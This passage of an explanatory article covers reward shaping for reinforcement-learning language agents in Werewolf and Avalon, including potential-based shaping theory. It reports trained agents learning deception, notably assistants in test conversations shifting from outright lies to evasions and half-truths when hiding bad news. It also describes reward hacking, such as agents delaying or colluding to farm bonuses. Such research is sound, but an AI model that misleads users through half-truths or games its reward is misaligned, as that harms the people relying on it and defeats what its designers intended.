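# Intermediate reward shaping for reinforcement-learning agents in Werewolf and Avalon

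## How do Werewolf and Avalon work, and how are language agents trained to play them?

Werewolf and Avalon are social deduction games, party games in which every player has a secret role and a small team tries to hide among a larger one. Members of the small team know each other, while most of the larger team know only their own role and have to work out who is lying from what players say and how they vote. Since about 2023, researchers have used both games to study language agents, programs in which a large language model reads the game so far and produces a player's words and moves. Many of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which they play batches of games and, after each batch, a training algorithm makes the choices that led to reward more likely.

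The obvious reward is an outcome reward, which an agent gets at the end of the game for winning. Many researchers add intermediate rewards during the game, for example for a correct vote or a correct guess at someone's role. This is usually called reward shaping. How an added reward affects an agent's play, and how much it lies, depends closely on the rules of the game.

### Werewolf

The rules of Werewolf vary between experiments. A convenient starting point is the seven-player text environment from *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2024). It has two Werewolves and five players on the village side: a Seer, a Doctor and three Villagers.

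Each round starts at night. The Werewolves choose a player to kill. The Seer picks one player and learns whether that player is a Werewolf. The Doctor picks one player to save without knowing whom the Werewolves chose, and nobody dies if both chose the same player. In the morning everyone hears who died, if anyone did, and the survivors speak in turn. They can claim a role truthfully or falsely, share or withhold what they have learned, accuse others, and defend themselves or others. Then each player votes or abstains, and the player with the most votes leaves the game. The village wins once both Werewolves are out, and the Werewolves win once there are as many of them as remaining villagers.

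Under that last condition, the village can lose after one wrong vote if the Doctor never guesses right. The first night leaves two Werewolves and four villagers. If the village then exiles a villager, three remain, and the second night's kill leaves two against two, which ends the game.

A Werewolf who told the truth on the first day would face four hostile votes with only one ally, so the Werewolves have to lie about who they are, and they do better still if suspicion falls on a villager. The village side has to pool information that is divided among its players. What the Seer learns at night is of little use until the others hear and believe it, but a Seer who speaks up becomes the natural target for the next night, and a Werewolf can also claim to be the Seer. Plain Villagers have only the public record of claims and votes, and have to compare their readings of it.

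*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) had one model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, play all eight seats in a version of Werewolf with four plain Villagers, for 500 games per set of rules. Under the standard rules, the village won 73.4% of the games. The researchers had already found a simple routine behind this imbalance in pilot games, where the Seer revealed their role at once and the Doctor protected the Seer every night. They then barred the Doctor from protecting themselves or the same player twice in a row, let tied votes eliminate nobody, and rotated the order of speaking and voting. The village's win rate fell to 56.7%. Comparing win rates from different Werewolf papers therefore tells us little unless the rules match.

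Werewolf's roles often differ between versions. Some versions have a Witch instead of a Doctor. In the common rules, the Witch has one potion that saves the night's victim and one that kills. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) uses a seven-player game with a guard instead of a Doctor and an elected sheriff whose vote counts one and a half times.

One Night Ultimate Werewolf, or One Night Werewolf for short, is a shorter variant with one night, one day of discussion and one vote. Some roles can swap cards during the night. If the Seer sees a Werewolf card in front of a player and the Robber then takes it, the Seer's information is out of date by morning. Later experiments use this game's Minion, a player who knows who the Werewolf is and wins with the werewolf team. The Minion helps the team almost entirely by talking, trying to persuade the other players to vote for someone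 other than the Werewolf.

In *Learning to Discuss Strategically*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2024) analyzed how discussion affects a three-player One Night game with two Werewolves and a Robber. They looked for equilibria, sets of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Without discussion, there is an equilibrium in which the Robber swaps roles with a random Werewolf, votes for that player and always wins. With discussion, and assuming both Werewolves come away with the same beliefs, the Robber's expected payoff in the equilibria they derive depends only on the probability the Werewolves assign to no swap having taken place. The Robber does best when that probability is one half, whether or not a swap took place. The game is very small, but it shows clearly how a player's payoff can depend on what other players believe.

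### Avalon

Avalon has quests instead of player elimination, and its two teams are called good and evil. *AVALONBENCH* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic roles. The good team has Merlin and several Servants of Arthur, while the smaller evil team has the Assassin and one or more Minions of Mordred (unrelated to the Minion in One Night Werewolf). Merlin and the evil players know which side everyone is on, but the Servants do not.

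In each round of Avalon, the players talk, and then the current leader proposes a team for the quest, for example three of the five players. Everyone votes on the proposal openly and simultaneously. If a strict majority approves, the team goes on the quest. If not, the next player becomes leader and proposes again. After four rejections in a row, the fifth team goes without a vote. Each team member then secretly plays "pass" or "fail", and a single "fail" is usually enough to make the quest fail. Everyone learns how many fails were played, but not who played them.

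In Avalon, evil wins if three of the five quests fail. If three succeed, the Assassin guesses which player is Merlin. Evil wins if the guess is right, and good wins if it is wrong.

An evil player can sabotage a quest only as a member of its team, and the team needs approval from the players, most of whom are good. Evil players therefore have to appear good and explain any failed quest they were on. Good players can learn a lot by combining the record of quests and votes. One "fail" from a team of three proves that at least one of the three is evil, and each further quest and public vote narrows the possibilities.

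If Merlin openly named the evil players, the Assassin could identify Merlin and win the game for evil. Light and colleagues give an example in which a player reasons so accurately about who is evil that the Assassin correctly guesses that the player is Merlin. Servants often pretend to know more than they do so that the Assassin will guess one of them instead. Both sides therefore use deception, which matters when counting an agent's false statements.

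### Learning from reward

Early language models played these games badly when given only a prompt. In Light and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT won 22.2% of its games on the good side against simple rule-based evil players, while a rule-based good player that ignored all dialogue and looked only at failed quests won 38.2%. Results like this gave researchers a reason to train agents on the games.

Training changes the agent's policy, the rule that gives a probability to each thing the agent might say or do in a given situation. A reward is a number that the training program assigns at some point in the game, and the return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment to the end of the game. If the only reward is 1 for a win, every moment of a won game has a return of 1, including moments when the agent said something that hurt its chances.

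An algorithm needs the advantage, which is how much better or worse a return was than expected. One way to get the expected return is to train a critic, a second model that estimates the reward still to come from a given position.

For example, a Villager on the first day might either name a suspect or say something vague, each with probability 50%. The critic estimates the village's chance of winning at 0.4. If the Villager names a suspect and the village goes on to win, the return is 1, the advantage is 0.6, and the learning step raises the probability of naming a suspect in such positions to, say, 52%. If the village loses, the advantage is minus 0.4 and the probability goes down. Nothing in this step checks whether the suspect was a Werewolf. Over thousands of games, good accusations should precede wins more often than bad ones do, and the luck should average out, but this is hard to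 achieve with a single reward at the end of a long conversation among seven people. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) points out that in Werewolf a poor turn can get a high advantage because the game ended well, and that one team always wins, however badly both played.

Two algorithms are common in this field. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) normally uses a critic, as in the example, and limits how much any single update can change the policy, so that a few lucky games do not change it drastically. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization) has no critic. The agent plays a group of games from the same or a comparable start, and GRPO compares each game's reward with the group's average. If a win earns 1 and a loss 0, an agent that wins one game out of four has an average of 0.25, so the won game is 0.75 above average and each lost game is 0.25 below. GRPO then rescales these differences and,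 in the simplest version, makes everything the agent said in the won game more likely. If the agent loses all four games, the differences are zero and the group provides no learning signal. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, chose GRPO partly because a critic would have to model the behaviour of all the other players.

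The agent also needs opponents. In self-play, these are copies of itself, usually including older ones so that it doesn't learn to beat only its latest version. In *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) filled about three of the nine seats in each game with the newest versions and drew the rest from the last 500 saved ones. They trained separate models for the two sides, and gave the Werewolves five training iterations for every one the village got because they found the Werewolves' speech much harder to optimise. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the opponents fixed while their agent learned. This is simpler, but an agent can do well by exploiting quirks of those particular opponents.

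### Three ways to join a language model to reinforcement learning

The lightest approach leaves the language model unchanged and trains a small policy to choose among candidates that the model writes. Xu and colleagues took this approach in their system, strategic language agents, because they had seen a bias in how GPT-4 played rock-paper-scissors. In all 100 games, GPT-4 reasoned correctly that it should play at random, but it then played Rock too often. In Werewolf, such a habit makes a player easy to predict. In their system, the model first writes down a guess at each player's role and reliability, then proposes several different statements or actions. The policy, a separate network trained with reinforcement learning, picks one.

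A separate strategic network can also decide what to say, while a language model puts it into words. Wu and colleagues built such a network, called the Thinker. One language model, the Listener, turns every speech into a table of what the speaker has claimed about each player. The Thinker reads these tables, chooses the agent's actions, and fills in a table of the same form with the claims the agent should make in its next speech. Another language model, the Presenter, writes the speech, and a filter sends it back if it doesn't follow the Thinker's instructions. The Thinker learned first by imitating records of 18,800 human games and then through PPO. Jin and colleagues built a similar but simpler system, in which the trained policy only chooses a tactic, such as "Honest Evidence" or "Deceptive Accusation", and the language model writes a speech that uses it.

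The most direct approach is to train the language model's own weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train open models of roughly 4 to 14 billion parameters. The trained model controlled either one player or every player on a side.

These designs differ in which parts of an agent's speech the reward can influence. A policy that picks among candidate messages can learn to prefer deceptive ones, but it cannot produce a lie that the language model never generates. A network like the Thinker can instruct the language model to make a false claim, but the language model still determines the wording. When training changes the language model's own weights, the reward can affect every word. These differences follow from how the systems work and do not show that agents of the last type actually lie more.

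The designs also differ in how a researcher can compare an agent's public claims with its private beliefs. *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game* (2025) prompts the model to reason "only to yourself" before it speaks to the other players, and the model's answer contains both the reasoning and the speech. The Thinker has an additional output that predicts every player's identity, so a researcher can see its actual deduction even when its instructions for the speech contradict it.

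### The intermediate rewards

During training the game program knows every hidden role, although the players do not. It can therefore score a great deal more than the final result:

- A vote reward: a Villager gains a point for voting against a player who really is a Werewolf.
- A survival reward: a Werewolf gains a little for every day it stays in the game.
- A night-action reward: the Doctor gains a point for saving the player whom the Werewolves attacked.
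- A belief reward: a Servant lists the players it takes to be evil, and the program compares the list with the true roles.
- An utterance reward: a single speech gets a score of its own, for instance from a second model that grades it.
- An influence reward: the other players vote on an Avalon team before and after they hear the agent's message, and the agent gains if their votes move the way it wanted.
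- A penalty: the agent loses points for an answer that the program cannot read, or for giving away its team's secrets in public.

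## What do agents learn when only the win is rewarded?

Researchers can also leave out these signals and reward the agent only for the result. Zhang and colleagues did this in six hidden-role games. Besides Werewolf, One Night Werewolf and Avalon, they used Secret Hitler, where players elect governments that pass policies, and Spyfall and Deception, where players look for a culprit through questions or clues. In every game, the model being trained controlled one player, and fixed language models controlled the rest. The model's role changed from game to game, so it had to learn both good and evil roles. It received 1 if its side won and 0 if it lost, so its average reward was the share of games it won.

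| Game | Average over training | End of training | Other reported values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avalon | 0.25 | 0.39 | started at 0.23 |
| Werewolf | not given | 0.38 | peaked at 0.88 |
| One Night Werewolf | 0.52 | close to its start | |
| Secret Hitler | 0.61 | 0.63 | |
| Spyfall | 0.40 | 0.50 | |
| Deception | 0.48 | 0.50 | peaked at 0.75 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that outcome rewards alone don't reliably teach these games. They see Secret Hitler as the clearest success and suggest that its elections and policies give players unusually clear evidence about the teams. But that run ended only slightly above its average, so the agent may have been winning about that often from early on. In Avalon, the average of 0.25 means the agent spent most of the run near its starting level.

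The Werewolf peak is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues take it as a sign that the agent found useful ways of accusing and voting but didn't keep them, but it could also be luck. Several of the reported values (0.88, 0.38, 0.63, 0.75, 0.50) fall almost exactly on eighths, which is consistent with averages over eight games, although the paper doesn't give the batch size. An agent with a constant 50% chance of winning would win at least seven games out of eight in about one batch in 28. Changing roles add more noise, because a batch with more seats on the stronger side raises the average without any learning. Zhang and colleagues also don't name the model or give the number of games for these runs, so the curves are weak evidence about what longer training could do.

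### Why a win is a weak signal

Every move in a game gets the same reward, even though good play can lose and bad play can win, so the agent needs many games for luck to average out. Suppose a well-judged accusation raises the village's chance of winning from 40% to 45%, which would be a lot for one speech. It would take roughly 780 games with the accusation and 780 without it for the difference in wins to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for telling an effect from chance. A training algorithm makes many small updates to the policy before it has that much evidence, and a large share of them are in the wrong direction.

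With GRPO, a group of games provides no learning signal if the agent loses all of them. An agent that wins 23% of its games, the starting level in Avalon, loses all eight games in a group about one time in eight, and an agent that wins 5% does so about two times in three. The signal can also disappear later in training. Wang, Luo and colleagues report in *Breaking the Impasse* that language agents in self-play often drift into uniform behaviour, after which the results become predictable. Some researchers therefore avoid the plain win signal from the start. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025), for example, selects its Werewolf training data step by step, using votes, simple rules and a verifier.

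### The Assassin's guess

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version of the Avalon experiment in which the trained player kept one role throughout, comparing the Assassin, Merlin, a Servant and a Minion. The reward was still 1 if the player's team won and 0 if it lost, with no extra feedback on who Merlin was.

Only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily. Its replies also became much shorter early in training. In the games Zhang and colleagues examined, the trained Assassin often just agreed briefly during discussions and votes, and saved its effort for guessing Merlin.

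The Assassin's role is easier to learn because, if good wins three quests, the Assassin's guess at who Merlin is decides the game. In a five-player game the Assassin has three good players to choose from, so a blind guess succeeds a third of the time. An Assassin that learned to find Merlin two times in three would turn another third of those games from losses into wins. That effect is far larger than that of almost any single speech, and the result follows immediately. Merlin's chances, by contrast, depend on proposals, votes and hints spread over the whole game, and on whether the Servants pick up the hints without the Assassin noticing.

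An outcome reward can teach a skill well when one decision determines most of the payoff. Zhang and colleagues' experiment supports this but doesn't quite prove it, since they report the Assassin's reward and reply length but not how often it named Merlin correctly. Saying less might also have helped the Assassin by giving less away. Its quiet style suited its opponents, which were fixed language models that couldn't learn to suspect a player who agrees with everything, as human players might.

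### The case for rewarding only the win

Every intermediate reward is based on its designer's guess about what helps a team win, and the guess can be wrong. A Merlin agent rewarded for voting against every team that includes an evil player could earn that reward in game after game while revealing its role to the Assassin. An outcome reward depends only on winning, so an agent cannot score well while losing.

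A reward for winning is also easy to compute and hard to dispute, since the game program determines the winner from the rules. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a main reason for training on games. The usual alternative for social skills is to have a second language model grade conversations, but such judges are expensive and inconsistent, and agents learn to exploit them.

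Winning here, though, means only beating the opponents used in training by any means the rules allow, including lying and habits that work against just one particular model. In their later full-game training, Zhang and colleagues use intermediate rewards for learning but still keep the win rate as a separate test.

### Where outcome-only training worked

A study by He and colleagues got much better results from almost the same reward. It used games from the collection in *SocialGym* (2026), which had left open whether reinforcement learning on game outcomes would bring broad gains. The researchers trained agents on a six-player Werewolf and two word games, Undercover and Insider. They used Spyfall, Chameleon and Resistance only for testing. Resistance has Avalon's team votes and secret fail cards but no Merlin.

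Training had two stages. First, the model imitated turns from 292 games that stronger models had won. Then it played one seat with GRPO, with frozen copies of the imitation-trained model as teammates and a larger model, Gemma-3-27B, as the opposing team. It received a positive reward for a win, a negative one for a loss, and a penalty for answers that the program couldn't read. For testing, the trained model controlled a whole team against Gemma. Its win rates, rounded, were:

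| Model | Training games: untrained, after imitation, after outcome reward | Test games: same stages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29%, 49%, 81% | 20%, 33%, 37% |
| Qwen3-4B | 33%, 57%, 81% | 39%, 40%, 54% |
| Qwen3-32B | 42%, 61%, 82% | 46%, 48%, 56% |

The improvement on the training games is solid. A second full run of the 4-billion-parameter model also reached 81%, and ten runs with about half as many games per update averaged 75%. The gain on the test games is less certain. The 54% comes from the point in the main run where the model did best on those games, and the second run had fallen to 38% by the same point. The ten smaller runs, which He and colleagues measured at a fixed point, averaged 46%, above the 40% after imitation.

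Model size is unlikely to explain why this worked when Zhang and colleagues saw so little progress, because even the smallest model learned, and theirs had 4 billion parameters or more. Fixed opponents can't fully explain the difference either, since both teams used them. They do seem to make training more stable. When He and colleagues let one model play both sides, it improved for 40 updates and then collapsed around update 90, producing text until it hit the length limit.

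The imitation stage is a better candidate. A model that already plays sensibly wins often enough to learn from its wins, and wastes fewer games on unreadable answers. *One Model, All Roles* gives some support for this. Self-play rewarded by the game's result raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%, but only with several safeguards. The model first imitated expert human games, GPT-5 checked each turn and removed the credit for bad ones, and the researchers stopped training when quality fell. The paper reports that training fails easily without these measures. The reward also slightly favored survival, since players who went out early got only 75% of it.

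The number of games may matter too. He and colleagues played 36 starting positions eight times each in every update, for 180 updates, or about 52,000 games. They also measured progress on 360 fixed games for each set, where a real gain is much easier to see than in a noisy training curve. Nobody has changed these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell which of them made the difference.

Two software tutorials suggest that training can require less when the model learns only the werewolf side. In a seven-player game, werewolves trained on wins and losses with AgentScope, a toolkit for building language agents, reportedly raised their win rate from about 50% to about 85%. In a tutorial from ModelScope, a platform for open models, a 7-billion-parameter model reached a win rate of about 60% against a fixed 235-billion-parameter model in about 20 training steps. The tutorial describes no imitation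 stage. A related nine-player run on ModelScope was set to use only about 4,800 games. These are developers' demonstrations of their own tools, without repeated runs or tests against new opponents, so they are weaker evidence than He and colleagues' results. AgentScope itself recommends adding intermediate rewards where possible, because rewarding only the result can slow training.

### What the winning agents learned

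In He and colleagues' experiment, the village side learned mainly to vote together. After training, Seers announced their findings in 63% of their speeches, up from 35% after imitation, and the villagers voted unanimously in 64% of rounds, up from 35%. In 37 of 60 test games, all the villagers voted for the same Werewolf on the first day, and they won 36 of those games. This looks rather like the Assassin's guess, since the first vote has a large effect on a short game and the villagers learned to coordinate it.

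Nothing in the reward favoured natural conversation, and the agents often repeated earlier speeches. In one game, the Seer told the others it seemed suspicious that two players were pushing to target a player called Shirley. The other villagers, including Shirley, repeated the speech word for word. They then voted out a Werewolf and won. Near-copies of earlier speeches rose from 19% of the agents' speeches after imitation learning to 52% partway through training, then fell.

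The hidden side, such as the Werewolves, learned to deceive differently. Accusations against players it knew to be innocent rose from 22% of its speeches to 34%, while statements it knew to be false fell from 13% to 8%. According to He and colleagues, this is because the record of the game can often disprove a factual claim but not a suspicion. They found a similar change outside the games, in test conversations where an assistant has a reason to hide bad news such as a product fault. With longer training, outright falsehoods fell from 47% of conversations to 31%, but evasions and half-truths rose from 27% to 45%, and the share of truthful conversations didn't change significantly.

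The village side's skills also carried over to a new opponent, Qwen3.8-27B, better than the hidden side's did. Across all six games, the village side and its equivalents improved by about 16 percentage points against Qwen, much as they had against Gemma. Training raised the hidden side's win rate from 52% to 74% against Gemma but left it at 37.5% against Qwen. The deception it learned seems to be specific to Gemma.

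Longer training made this narrowness worse. Between updates 180 and 240, the 4-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 81% to 86% on the training games but fell from 54% to 45% on the test games. In Resistance, the share of missions its spies sabotaged fell from 98% to 60%, and their wins fell from 52 out of 60 games to 27. In Chameleon, one player doesn't know the secret word but can still win after being caught if they guess it. In one such game, the model correctly guessed "rabbit" at update 180. At update 240, in the same position, it said "I need to eat some cheese" and guessed "moo", a clue it had itself given earlier.

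## When does an added reward change the best strategy?

With an outcome reward alone, the strategy that earns the most reward is always the one that wins most often. Adding other rewards may make a different strategy earn the most.

In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) gives an example of a bicycle whose best strategy changes when a reward is added. The bicycle loses a point with every move and gains 100 at its destination. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the destination. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point from each trip forward and back, and it scores more by going back and forth forever than by arriving. Similarly, in a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding towards a goal without penalising it for riding away, and it rode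 in circles around its starting point.

### A villager who gains from delay

The same problem can arise in Werewolf. Consider a game with one werewolf, eight villagers and no Doctor, in which the village has three votes before it loses. One villager has worked out who the werewolf is. If the villager shares the evidence on the first day, everyone believes it and the village wins by exiling the werewolf. The villager could also keep quiet and vote for the werewolf each day while the others vote for someone else. Suppose the villager survives until the third vote, when the village has a 40% chance of exiling the werewolf.

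With a reward of 1 for a win, speaking up has an expected reward of 1 and waiting has an expected reward of 0.4. If every vote against a werewolf adds 1 point, speaking up earns one vote reward, for a total of 2, and waiting earns three, for a total of 3.4. The villager now does better by waiting, even though the village loses most of the games in which the villager waits.

A smaller vote reward would solve the problem in this case. If each correct vote is worth *w*, speaking up earns 1 + *w* and waiting earns 0.4 + 3*w*, so waiting is better only if *w* is above 0.3. But this limit depends on how much waiting lowers the village's chance of winning, which the designer usually doesn't know. If the village still had a 90% chance of winning after waiting, waiting would be better for any *w* above 0.05.

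### Paying for changes in the position

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a type of added reward that avoids this problem altogether. The designer gives every state of the game, *s*, a score Φ(*s*), called its potential. When the game moves from state *s* to state *s′*, the agent receives

F = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*).

Here γ is the discount, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A reward two steps from now is multiplied by γ², and with γ = 1 all rewards count equally.

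An agent gains extra reward when its position improves and loses that reward if the position gets worse again. In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 with each move towards the destination, so the agent now loses 3 extra points when it moves back. It loses 2 points in total on a trip forward and back, the same as without the added reward.

The general proof is a short sum. In a game of three steps, the additions are:

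| Step | Added reward | Contribution to the return |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ to s₁ | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) |
| s₁ to s₂ | γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁) | γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) |
| s₂ to s₃ | γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂) | γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) |

In the last column, γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel and only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. In longer games, too, everything cancels except the potentials of the first and last states. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, the added rewards sum to −Φ(s₀), whatever happened in between. The agent can't influence where the game starts, so every strategy's return changes by the same amount and the ranking of strategies stays the same. Klassen points out that a nearly optimal strategy therefore also remains nearly optimal.

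For the villager, the potential could be the share of werewolves the village has exiled, with γ = 1. It stays at 0 after a failed vote and rises to 1 when the village exiles the only werewolf. The villager then gets an added reward of 1 for the exile, whichever day it happens, and nothing for correct votes that fail. Speaking up is worth 2 and waiting is worth 0.8, so the villager no longer gains by waiting.

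This version still leaves the potential at 1 after a win. With one werewolf, this is harmless because it only doubles the reward for winning. With two, it can give a higher average reward to a plan that wins less often. Suppose one plan wins half the time and exiles no werewolves when it loses, while another wins only 40% of the time but exiles one werewolf when it loses. Counting the potential at the end, the first plan earns an average of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The second earns 0.4 for its wins, another 0.4 from the potential in those games, and 0.3 from the potential of 0.5 in the 60% of games it loses, for a total of 1.1.

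Setting the final potential to zero fixes this. The village gains half a point when it exiles the first werewolf and loses it when the game ends, whether or not it wins, so the two plans are again worth 0.5 and 0.4. In the game with a single werewolf, the exile ends the game, so the added reward is always zero.

The discount in F also has to match the one the agent uses for its other rewards. If the agent doesn't discount but the designer uses γ = 0.9 in F, the additions no longer cancel. A village that has exiled one of two werewolves would lose 0.05 for every further step of the game, which gives it a reason to end the game sooner even when that doesn't help it win.

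Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus added to the reward can lead to a worse strategy in some environment, unless the designer knows more about that environment. A fixed bonus for correct votes can still be harmless. In the first version of the villager example, speaking up remains the better choice with a bonus of 0.1, but only because of the specific numbers used.

*ARMS* (2026) describes another safe change for games without chance, which is to replace the rewards with new ones that rank outcomes in the same order. This is less useful for Werewolf, where the roles are random and the agents' word choices are partly random. Choosing between risky plans requires knowing how much better one result is than another, not only which is better.

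### When several agents learn

In a game with several learning agents, the best strategy for one depends on what the others do, so the question is whether the added rewards change the game's Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player gains by switching alone.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based rewards don't change a game's equilibria. If everyone else's strategies are fixed, the added rewards change the return of each of a player's strategies by the same amount, so the player's best reply stays the same. This is true of every player, so the equilibria stay the same too, however many players receive added rewards and even if each has a different potential. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations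 for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved the same result independently. They also proved the converse, that if the added rewards aren't potential-based, there may be a game whose equilibria they change.

The potential has to be a function of the state. It can use past votes and speeches because they are part of the game's record. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the single-agent result for potentials that depend on the whole history, which suits a game that is mostly conversation.

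The theorem matters more in hidden-role games because players often have to randomise. A werewolf who always claims to be the Seer is easy to catch. In an equilibrium, a player randomises between two moves only if both have the same expected return. A potential changes both returns equally, so the tie remains. *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues, 2019) shows for a single agent that potential-based shaping keeps randomised strategies optimal. A fixed bonus of even 0.01 for one of the two moves breaks the tie, and the original mixture is no longer an equilibrium. A small bonus is therefore safer when a player clearly prefers one move, as the villager does, than when a player randomises between bluffing and not bluffing.

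### What hidden roles change

The training program has access to every player's role, so it can use a potential that the players couldn't compute. For example, the village's potential could be higher while the Seer is alive, even though most villagers don't know who the Seer is.

Devlin and Kudenko's proof assumes that agents see the full state, although they note that the same argument works for potentials based on what an agent observes. *Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also makes the argument for agents with only a partial view. The cancellation also works for a potential based on secret roles, because the additions sum to −Φ(s₀) whatever roles the players receive. This amount may vary between deals, but a player's strategy doesn't affect the deal, so all of its strategies gain or lose the same amount on average.

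Fixed bonuses don't have this protection. Suppose the evidence suggests a 70% chance that a certain player is a werewolf. A villager who votes for that player has made a good decision but gets no bonus in three games out of ten, while a villager who guesses at random sometimes gets one. This averages out over many games, although it makes learning noisier. A more lasting problem is that a bonus for voting correctly doesn't account for what the vote reveals, as with the Merlin agent whose well-informed votes expose its role to the Assassin. With a potential-based reward, Merlin would lose any such gains by the end of the game.

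The program must also hide these rewards from the players during the game. A villager who saw the vote reward would know that the player it voted for was a werewolf. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distilled Reward Shaping* (2026) uses this kind of separation for language agents in general. The agent acts without the privileged information, and a second branch of the model, which has that information, provides the rewards for the agent's words.

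A score provided by a model may change as the model learns. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) say in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the earlier proofs all assumed that a state's potential stays the same. In the sum above, the two Φ(s₁) terms cancel only if the program uses the same value when the game enters s₁ and when it leaves. If the value changes in between, the difference stays in the return.

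### When both sides want a longer game

A game is zero-sum if one side's gain is always the other side's loss. Werewolf with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss is effectively zero-sum, since the two sides' rewards always add up to 1. Bonuses for both sides can change this. In the villager example, suppose the werewolf also gets 1 point for every vote it survives:

| | Villager | Werewolf | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
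| Win reward only, villager speaks up | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Win reward only, villager waits | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| With both bonuses, villager speaks up | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| With both bonuses, villager waits | 3.4 | 3.2 | 6.6 |

Now both players prefer the longer game. The werewolf has a reason to spare a villager who votes against it without convincing anyone, and the villager has a reason to remain unconvincing. The rewards favour this arrangement, although language agents might never find it during training.

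*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a more extreme case. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would do better if they both cooperated. If each player receives the sum of both rewards, mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán argues that a designer may have good reasons for such a change but should report it as a change to the problem rather than as a way to solve it faster.

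Losing the zero-sum property weakens the case for self-play. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria have the same expected payoff, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least that payoff against any opponent. Self-play can find such strategies if both copies learn by a "no-regret" method, which in the long run does as well on average as the best fixed strategy would have. In other games, as Garrido-Merchán explains, no-regret self-play is guaranteed to reach only a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed strategy instead. The pattern may work only because the players have adapted to each other, so there is no guarantee it will work against a new opponent.

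The stronger guarantee doesn't hold exactly for Werewolf, though. It would require each team to act like a single player and the training method to be no-regret, and nobody has shown that PPO or GRPO training of a language model is no-regret. The problem also matters less when only one side learns, because fixed opponents don't change their strategy in response to rewards.

Making the bonuses cancel between the teams would restore the zero-sum property, but not necessarily the original goal. If the werewolf loses a point whenever the villager gains one for a correct vote, the rewards again add up to 1. But the werewolf now gets −1 if the village exiles it on the first day and −2.4 on average if the villager waits, so it would rather be caught at once. Potentials avoid both problems, since they change each side's total by an amount that no strategy can affect.

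### What the agents actually learn

The theorem says which strategies are best, or which are in equilibrium. It doesn't say which of them an agent will reach with a limited amount of training. Devlin and Kudenko tested this with a small game for two agents. The first agent could choose a safe path worth 9 points or a risky one on which both agents had to pick the same action. They gained 10 points if they matched and lost 10 if they didn't. The researchers repeated each experiment 100 times:

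| Added reward | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| None | The best result, 10 points, in 72% of games |
| A potential that favours matching | The best result in 100% of games |
| A potential that favours mismatching | The safe path |
| A fixed bonus that favours mismatching | Mismatching |

With the bad potential, the agents never settled on mismatching, because it still wasn't an equilibrium, but they also stopped finding the best result. So a poor potential can lead agents to a poor equilibrium, even though it can't create a new one. With the fixed bonus, the agents learned to mismatch, because the 30-point bonus outweighed the 10-point loss.

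In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that for agents that keep an estimate of how good each action is in each state, adding a potential has the same effect as starting with different estimates, so a good potential works like a good first guess. Klassen notes that the ideal potential would be the value of each state under the best strategy, which in Werewolf means the chance of winning from that state. The share of exiled werewolves is only a rough substitute because it doesn't reflect whether the Seer is alive or whom the village trusts.

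This also means that potential-based shaping has no effect on the simplest version of GRPO, which compares the total rewards of several games from the same start. The added rewards have the same total in each game, so they cancel when GRPO subtracts the group average. They can speed up learning only if the algorithm uses the individual rewards within a game, as PPO does with its critic.

Fixed bonuses do affect those totals and may change the best strategy, but they can still be useful. A villager who votes almost at random can learn a lot from a reward for correct votes, and is unlikely to discover soon that delay would earn more. The bonus is likely to do more harm later, once the agent plays well enough to exploit it. Zhang and colleagues report that rewards for reading and influencing other players improved full-game play, although these rewards don't cancel over a game. They trained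 only one side at a time, and they checked the win rate separately. That check is important with any fixed bonus, because an agent that has learned to delay would earn more reward while winning less often.

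## What do rewards for votes, survival and night actions teach?

Four Werewolf systems give agents fixed bonuses and penalties for game events. Unlike potential-based rewards, these don't cancel out over a game. The systems differ in which events they reward, and even more in how large these rewards are compared with the reward for winning.

### Four systems

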